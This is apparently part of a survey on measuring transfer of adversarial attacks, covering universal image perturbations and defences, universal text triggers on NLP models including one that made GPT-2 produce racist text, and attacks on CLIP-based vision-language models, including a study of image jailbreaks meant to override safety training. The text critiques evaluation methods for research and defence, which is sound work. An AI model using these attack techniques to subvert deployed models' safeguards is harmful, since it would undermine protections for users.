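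*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports three success rates for a per-image attack with a budget of 4. The attack is PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes repeated small gradient steps and clips the result to the budget. When crafted on a standard ResNet-50, it succeeds on 100% of images on that network and 0.4% on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. When crafted on the adversarially trained network, it succeeds on 32.2% there. The defence therefore appears to lower the success rate by 99.6 points, but 31.8 of those points, about a third, come from testing it with an attack crafted on the standard network. The other 67.8 points are real protection, so the defence is still a good one.

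### Fine-tuning in 2017

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-F on ten of its own universal perturbations, then crafted a new one on the fine-tuned network. Because they tested the defense with this new perturbation, the fall in the fooling rate from 93.7% to 76.2% was real protection, though the error rate on clean images rose slightly.

During fine-tuning, the researchers scaled the pattern separately for each image, using the smallest factor that fooled the network, because adding it at full strength led to more overfitting. For the second round, they used ten patterns crafted on the fine-tuned network, and the fooling rate ended at 80.0%. Further rounds did not bring it below the 76.2% reached after the first round.

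A test with the original ten patterns would probably have looked much better, since the network had just trained on them.

### New patterns from the old network

Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, leave the original weights unchanged and insert small trainable units in at most six layers. In each of those layers, the units repair the half of the filter outputs that a perturbation can disturb most, as estimated from the size of the filters' weights. For training, they craft 25 perturbations per network and combine these at random to make 2,000 synthetic ones.

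For testing, they crafted five more patterns per network. Each had to fool the network on at least 80% of 10,000 held-out training images, and no two could have a normalised inner product above 0.15. The first condition guards against a weak attack, and the second against testing the same pattern five times. The second is less strict than it looks, because a shifted copy of a pattern can pass it.

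The table shows accuracy on the validation images for patterns crafted on the same network without its defence.

| Network | Clean images, no defence | Perturbed, no defence | Perturbed, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% | 54.2% |
| VGG-F | 58.4% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% | 65.3% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 27.0% | 76.1% |

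Borkar and colleagues call this test white-box because the crafting and evaluation networks have the same name, but the attacker doesn't know about the added units. The test shows that the defence copes with patterns it wasn't trained on, which the 2017 experiment gave good reason to doubt. It doesn't show what happens when the attacker adapts to the defence.

They ran that second test, taking gradients through both the defence and the network. The CaffeNet results also include an earlier defence, the Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN), which tries to clean each image before classification.

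| CaffeNet with | Accuracy, patterns crafted without the defence | Fooling rate, pattern crafted through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10.9% | 90% |
| PRN | about 49% | 87% |
| Feature regeneration | 54.2% | at most 42% |

(The paper gives PRN's accuracy as an average over clean and perturbed images. The 49% assumes that PRN doesn't affect clean ones.)

PRN looks nearly as good as the newer defence against old patterns, but it hardly protects the network against new ones. The attack was aiming for a fooling rate of 85%, so the rates of 87% and 90% show only that it reached its target both times, and PRN's 3-point advantage may mean nothing. The newer defence held the attacker to 42% through 600 passes over the crafting images. That version had trained further on patterns crafted against the defence itself, and the PRN model apparently had not, which may explain part of the gap.

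A direct attack can also be too weak. An attacker with access to the defended network can still use a pattern crafted on the undefended one, so the best available attack should lower accuracy at least as much as that pattern does. On ResNet-152 with HGD, another defence that cleans images first, a direct gradient attack left an accuracy of 68.9%. Patterns crafted with the same method on the undefended network had already lowered accuracy to about 68%, assuming HGD doesn't affect clean images. The direct attack gained nothing, so the 68.9% may be due as much to poor optimisation as to a good defence. A cautious tester runs both attacks and reports the lower accuracy.

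### Training against an attack that keeps changing

The 2017 defence used a fixed pool of patterns, and later methods let the pattern change during training. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, look for weights *w* that solve

minimise over *w* the maximum over *v* of the average loss *L*( *f*(*x* + *v*; *w*), *y* )

with *v* inside the budget. For each batch of images, they take one step that changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and then one step that changes the pattern to raise it. They keep a single pattern throughout, which makes the training about twice as expensive as usual.

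They then crafted a new universal perturbation against each finished network. They report accuracy instead of the fooling rate, which also counts wrong predictions that the perturbation corrects. The table shows results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8.

| Training | Clean images | New universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-image attacks, one gradient step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
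| Per-image attacks, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |

On ImageNet, with a budget of 10, accuracy under a new perturbation rose from 3.9% to 42.0% for AlexNet and from 7.2% to 74.4% for ResNet-101. Since the attacker crafts a new perturbation against each network, these gains don't depend on outdated ones. AlexNet's gain came with a 7-point drop in accuracy on clean images.

These results support a claim about universal perturbations only. Shafahi and colleagues also attacked two of their CIFAR-10 networks with per-image PGD, again crafting the attack on the network being tested. The networks' accuracy was 91.8% and 91.6% under universal perturbations, but 17.2% and 2.6% under PGD. Crafting on the right model doesn't help if the tester uses the wrong kind of attack. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that spot faked images. PGD succeeded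 at most 0.3% of the time against five detectors trained on PGD attacks, while a simpler one-step attack succeeded 7% to 43% of the time.

In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) treat training as a game in rounds. In each round, the classifier trains on all the universal perturbations from earlier rounds, and then the attacker crafts a new one against it. They mainly measure accuracy under the newest perturbation before the classifier has trained on it, so every point on their curves comes from a perturbation crafted against the network being tested.

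On CIFAR-100, Pérolat and colleagues used a budget of 8, and accuracy under the newest perturbation nearly matched accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 16, and standard per-image adversarial training gave no protection, although it had worked well for Shafahi and colleagues at 8. Pérolat and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger budget, which seems right. Keeping the old perturbations in the training set may also matter. In the second round of the 2017 experiment, the new pool of ten replaced the old one, and the fooling rate rose. Forgetting could explain the rise, but so could chance, since each round ended with a single new pattern.

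### Recent defences and outsiders

Newer work still uses patterns crafted on the undefended network. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found that universal patterns produce unusually low uncertainty in a network's deeper layers, as if a few features dominated the rest. Their repair fine-tunes the network on images altered to have the same effect, so it doesn't require a universal pattern. They crafted eight targeted patterns for each of seven networks and tested them before and after the repair. The share of images given the attacker's chosen label fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points.

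This is strong evidence that the repair disables existing patterns, which matters to an owner who downloads a public network and repairs it privately. But the paper's threat model gives the attacker the target's weights, so the attacker could craft a new pattern on the repaired network, and the 2.8% doesn't measure how often that would succeed.

The 2.8% figure may not even apply to a well-informed outsider. Sun and colleagues have published their code, so an attacker could repair another copy of the public network and craft perturbations on it. The 2.8% does not measure how well this attack would work, but several studies of other defences show that crafting on a defended network makes a large difference.

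In the per-image tests by Awad and colleagues, adversarially trained targets averaged 48.1% accuracy against perturbations from standard networks, but only 13.2% against perturbations from other adversarially trained networks. Fenaux and colleagues tested nine per-image attacks on 66 defended CIFAR-10 networks, which mislabel 12.3% of clean images on average. The best attack from undefended networks raised that error rate by 4.6 percentage points, and the best from a defended network raised it by 17.2. On ImageNet, the corresponding increases were 3.7 and 8.2 points.

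Borkar and colleagues' results with universal patterns support the same conclusion, though less strongly. They crafted patterns on a defended ResNet-152 and tested them on defended versions of VGG-F, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Converted to plain accuracy, the results are about 3 to 5 points lower than with patterns crafted on the undefended ResNet-152. They conclude that their defence stops transfer between defended networks. The defence does limit the damage, but their main comparison uses patterns crafted on undefended networks, which understates how strong an outside attacker could be.

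The largest difference comes from image-cleaning purifiers. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD attacks crafted on the classifier alone succeed on 16.5% of images on average across eight purifiers. When the attacker crafts through a ninth purifier placed in front of the same classifier, the average rises to 79.5%. The published averages, 25.7% and 80.4%, also include the classifier with no purifier. The attacker in this test knows the classifier but not the purifier, so an attacker who knew neither would probably do worse.

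These studies disagree about which crafting networks work better against undefended targets. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were also better here, leaving an accuracy of 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for undefended ones. Fenaux and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-10, where undefended crafting networks raised the error rate by 71 points on average and defended ones by at most 22. The perturbation budget is a likely reason, since Awad and colleagues allowed 16 levels, while Fenaux and colleagues allowed 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. An outsider who doesn't know whether the target is defended could try both kinds of crafting network, so a test of outsider risk should use both.

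Hiding the defence doesn't seem to help much. Fenaux and colleagues modelled the choice as a game in which the owner either reveals or conceals whether the network is defended. Revealing this made the owner worse off in 11 of 18 cases, but never by more than about 1 point of accuracy.

### Matching the test to the claim

Even a claim about transfer between two models needs a success rate measured on the crafting model. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD attacks crafted on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeed on 8.4% of images on an adversarially trained ViT-B and 1.4% on an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B. Most of this sixfold difference comes from how hard the targets are to fool, rather than how close each is to ResNet-50. Attacks crafted on the targets themselves succeed on only 42.0% and 14.2% of images, so the transferred attacks reach 20% of that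 rate on ViT-B and 10% on ConvNeXt-B.

The table gives the test for each common claim about universal perturbations. All of them use new images.

| Claim | Craft on | Test on | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case robustness: how badly could someone with the weights fool this system? | The system itself, including any defence and preprocessing | The same system | The highest fooling rate over several attacks and runs, as a lower limit on the true worst case |
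| Risk from an outsider: how badly could someone without the weights fool it? | Networks the outsider could obtain, both defended and undefended | The system, or stand-ins kept separate as in the cross-model protocol | The cross-model rate, with the noise floor and the system's self-fooling rate beside it |
| Benefit of a defence: how much does it help? | The undefended network for the "before" rate and the defended network for the "after" rate | Each on the network used to craft it, plus the old patterns on the defended network | The difference between the two self-fooling rates, the change in clean accuracy, and the rate for old patterns as a separate result |
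| Similarity between models: do these two share weaknesses? | Each model in turn | Both models | All four rates, so that readers can allow for strong patterns and fragile targets |

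## The same measurement problem with text triggers and vision-language models

A universal trigger, the text counterpart of a universal perturbation, is a short, fixed string that changes a language model's output on most inputs it is added to. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) fitted triggers to particular models using those models' weights, so a high success rate on those models does not show whether the triggers work on others. The same problem is harder to notice in vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, because two models with different names can contain the same image encoder.

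### What replaces the fooling rate

For text classifiers, researchers usually report the drop in accuracy. If a classifier labels 89% of positive reviews correctly without the trigger and 27% with it, the drop is 62 percentage points. When the attacker wants one chosen output, researchers report a success rate, the share of inputs that produce that output.

A fooling rate is zero when nothing is added, because it compares each prediction with itself. A success rate may not be, since a model can give the chosen output anyway. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, therefore report a difference:

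effect = success rate with the trigger − success rate without it

Suppose model A gives the chosen output on 30% of inputs without the trigger and 35% with it, while model B goes from 0% to 25%. Model A has the higher success rate, but the trigger added only 5 points there and 25 on model B. (Meade and colleagues count negative differences as zero, which slightly raises the average for triggers that do nothing.)

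This subtraction doesn't remove the effect that adding any text would have. The closest equivalent of random noise would be an ordinary string of the same length. Wallace and colleagues did something similar for reading comprehension, where the trigger includes the answer the attacker wants, by also measuring how often that answer succeeds on its own.

### Text triggers on other models

Those tests used SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. Wallace and colleagues crafted four triggers on the BiDAF model, one each for "why", "who", "when" and "where" questions, and tested them on new questions. Of the three further test models, QANet has a different design from BiDAF, and the other two are versions of BiDAF that represent words differently, one with a pretrained network called ELMo and one from the characters in each word. The table averages the results for the four question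 types with equal weight.

| Tested on | Full trigger | Bare answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (crafting model) | 42.7% | 15.0% | 27.7 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 22.8% | 10.2% | 12.6 |
| BiDAF with characters | 15.9% | 4.6% | 11.3 |
| QANet | 16.6% | 10.6% | 6.0 |

The raw success rates are nearly equal on QANet and the character version, but the trigger adds about half as much on QANet. For "when" questions, the full trigger succeeds on 20.8% of QANet's answers and the bare answer on 19.2%, so the bare answer alone accounts for almost all of the transfer. After subtracting the bare answer's success rate, the ELMo and character versions of BiDAF are easier to attack than QANet, as the image results would suggest. The ELMo figure is uncertain, though, because it depends heavily on only 155 "why" questions. On the other three question types, the trigger adds about 4 points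 on both the ELMo version and QANet.

In a test on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, triggers lowered accuracy about as much on a held-out model as on the models used to craft them. Wallace and colleagues crafted the triggers on ESIM and DA together and kept a third model, DA with ELMo, for testing. Averaged over the three labels, accuracy fell by 59.2 points on ESIM, 56.9 on DA and 57.9 on DA with ELMo.

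The third model is related to DA, and all three were trained on the same dataset, SNLI. Wallace and colleagues found that the trigger words appear unusually often with a particular label in SNLI. Any model that has learned this bias is vulnerable, whatever its weights, so the test is weak evidence about models trained on other data.

They also tried one trigger on two sizes of the language model GPT-2. They crafted it on the smaller model, where it led to explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, compared with 58 of 100 from the larger model. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the samples show no clear gap between these two related models.

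Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, looked for triggers that read like ordinary English. They used two film-review classifiers, an LSTM (an older design that reads words in order) and BERT, a pretrained transformer. The table shows the drops in accuracy in percentage points.

| Crafted on | Tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Mean |
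|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | LSTM | 62.1 | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| LSTM | BERT | 13.9 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| BERT | LSTM | 41.3 | 25.3 | 33.3 |

The LSTM's triggers lose about half their effect when used on BERT, though this comparison is approximate because the top row is for eight-word triggers and the other rows may use a different length. A single transfer figure can also be misleading, since the results range from 14 to 51 points. Someone who tested only positive reviews would conclude that BERT largely resists these triggers.

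Song and colleagues then trained two LSTMs of the same design on different collections of reviews. Triggers crafted on one LSTM lowered the other's accuracy by 18 to 34 points. In this experiment, different training data weakened the triggers at least as much as a different architecture did.

Attackers have had less success with large language models. Meade and colleagues tested triggers described as universal on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently, sometimes failing even between two sizes of the same model.

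### Universal patterns on CLIP encoders

Many vision-language models process images with an encoder from the CLIP family. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. It can then classify a picture by finding the label whose text matches best, without training on that set of labels.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, crafted universal perturbations on pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders and tested them on nine others. The perturbation budget was 12, slightly above the usual 10. Their success rate is the relative drop in accuracy:

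success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy with the pattern) / clean accuracy

The ceiling on this rate depends on how many categories the dataset has. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy on ten categories would still score about 10% by guessing, so the attack's success rate would reach at most about 89%. With 100 categories, the ceiling would be near 99%.

The last column below shows how many of the nine test encoders share both their training recipe and their named training dataset with at least one encoder in the crafting pool.

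| Crafted on | ImageNet | Mean of eight datasets | Test encoders with a close relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 encoders | 56.0% | 69.2% | 1 |
| 32 encoders | 62.8% | 73.6% | 2 |
| 64 encoders | 63.4% | 75.6% | 4 |

A pattern crafted on a single CLIP encoder averages 48.4%. Meta-UAP, an older method that uses three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, averages 50.8%, so crafting on one CLIP encoder gave no advantage over crafting on those three classifiers.

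Huang and colleagues kept every test encoder out of the pools, but they didn't hold out whole families. The 64-encoder pool, for example, contains EVA02-E-14-plus, a close relative of the test encoder EVA02-E-14. The gain of about 6 points from 16 to 64 encoders could therefore come from the larger pool, the extra relatives or both. Relatives probably explain little of the 21-point gain from one encoder to 16. The 16-encoder pool has a close relative of only one test encoder, and raising a single encoder from 48% to 100% would add about 6 points to the average across the nine test encoders.

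The other five test encoders are OpenAI's. None of the encoders used for crafting was trained on OpenAI's dataset, so these five are the cleaner test. The new patterns beat the older methods on all of them.

### Shared encoders as hidden overlap

Huang and colleagues also tested the patterns on four vision-language models. These models use only two image encoders between them, so they are not four separate targets. The rates are averages over two captioning and two question-answering datasets, for the pattern crafted on 64 encoders.

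| Model | Image encoder | Relative drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 42.5% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 31.5% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 59.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 19.0% |

Neither encoder was in the crafting pool, although the pool included a close relative of the EVA encoder. These are therefore real cross-model results, but for two encoders rather than four. A result that held for four independent encoders would be better evidence of what to expect from a fifth.

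Sharing an encoder evidently doesn't make two models equally vulnerable. BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 differ by 40 points, perhaps partly because they take images of different sizes and the pattern had to be stretched to fit. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) suggests another reason. It compared attention maps and found that the image regions that matter most to an encoder alone can differ from those LLaVA uses when it writes an answer.

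Overlap becomes a serious problem when the shared encoder is also the crafting model. A pattern crafted on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and tested on LLaVA would look like a cross-model result, even though the attacker had the weights of LLaVA's entire image encoder. Testers can easily make this mistake. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) notes that many vision-language models use pretrained encoders such as CLIP, and that earlier attacks on closed commercial models usually craft on CLIP too. If a company keeps its encoder secret, an outside tester can't rule out an overlap.

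*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) shows the size of the effect most clearly. It tested per-image attacks with a budget of 8 on versions of LLaVA that had different image encoders but the same language model. The table shows CIDEr scores for captions generated after the attack. CIDEr measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. Lower scores mean better transfer.

| Crafted with ↓ / tested with → | CLIP | FARE | Robust ViT-H | Robust ViT-G |
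|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | **2.0** | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | **19.1** | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| Robust ViT-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | **44.1** | 95.1 |
| Robust ViT-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | **46.6** |

The attack crafted with CLIP destroys captions from the model that uses CLIP but barely affects the other three, even though all four share a language model. For this kind of attack, a model with a different image encoder counts as a different model, but one that differs only in its language model may not. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) also concludes that the damage passes mainly through the image encoder.

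FARE is a copy of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks while keeping its outputs close to the original's. *Robust-LLaVA* reports high transfer among the CLIP-based models, but the table shows high transfer only from FARE to CLIP. Attacks crafted with FARE cut the CLIP model's score by 65%, while attacks crafted with CLIP cut the FARE model's score by 3%. A likely reason is that fine-tuning removed the fragile features that the CLIP attack relies on but kept more robust ones that both encoders use. Testing only the attacks crafted with CLIP would make the two models look unrelated.

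The paper also describes transfer between the two robust encoders as strong. But an attack crafted on either one lowers the other's score by about 15 points, compared with 64 on its own model, and the attack crafted on ViT-H lowers FARE's score by more. The table shows little sign that attacks transfer better between robust encoders.

Papers disagree on which of these tests count as black-box. AdvCLIP, an earlier universal attack, assumes that the attacker has the public parent of the victim's encoder and calls this "quasi-black box", while Huang and colleagues class it as white-box. Malik and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the deployed model's weights but doesn't know how its owner alters images beforehand. *LAMP* (2026), a universal attack on models that take several images, assumes that the attacker has public pretrained models but knows nothing about the downstream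 ones. This assumption is realistic, but the downstream model could still contain one of the public encoders. A list of the encoders and their parent weights is more informative than any of these labels.

There is also evidence that a shared encoder isn't enough for transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested universal images meant to override safety training on more than 40 models. They found little or no transfer, even between models with the same encoder, except when the models were nearly identical. This is consistent with the captioning results, since making a model's answers worse is easier than controlling what it writes.

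### Which lessons carry over

Crafting on several models improves transfer for text as well as images. When Wallace and colleagues crafted triggers on two BiDAF models that differed only in their random starting weights, average success on the original BiDAF fell from 42.7% to 37.1%, but success on the three other models rose from 18.4% to 23.0%. The linear example of image perturbations predicts the same tradeoff.

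The choice of photographs used for crafting again matters less than the choice of models. Using COCO instead of ImageNet lowered the 16-encoder pattern's average from 69.2% to 65.4%. Preprocessing also matters. Malik and colleagues found that making strong random changes to the image before it reaches an undefended model restored the model's performance from near zero to about the level of robust models.

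The 30 to 33 point gap found with ImageNet classifiers can't be used to estimate the gap for text. The drop from the crafting model to other models was about 24 points for reading comprehension, roughly 35 for film reviews and zero for SNLI. In the cross-model protocol, using different architectures also isn't enough when text classifiers learned from the same biased dataset or vision-language models contain the same encoder.

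Text has no good equivalent of the perturbation budget either. The closest is trigger length, which has a large effect. In one of Wallace and colleagues' tests, accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger. Comparing triggers of different lengths is therefore like comparing image patterns with different budgets.

Adding even a short trigger to a text can change the correct answer, while changing pixel brightness by 10 levels in an image rarely does. For this reason, both trigger studies excluded openly positive and negative words from their tests on reviews. In natural language inference, one added word can turn a sentence that follows from another into one that contradicts it, so some of the measured errors may be correct answers to the altered text. Having people label a sample of the altered inputs would show how many.
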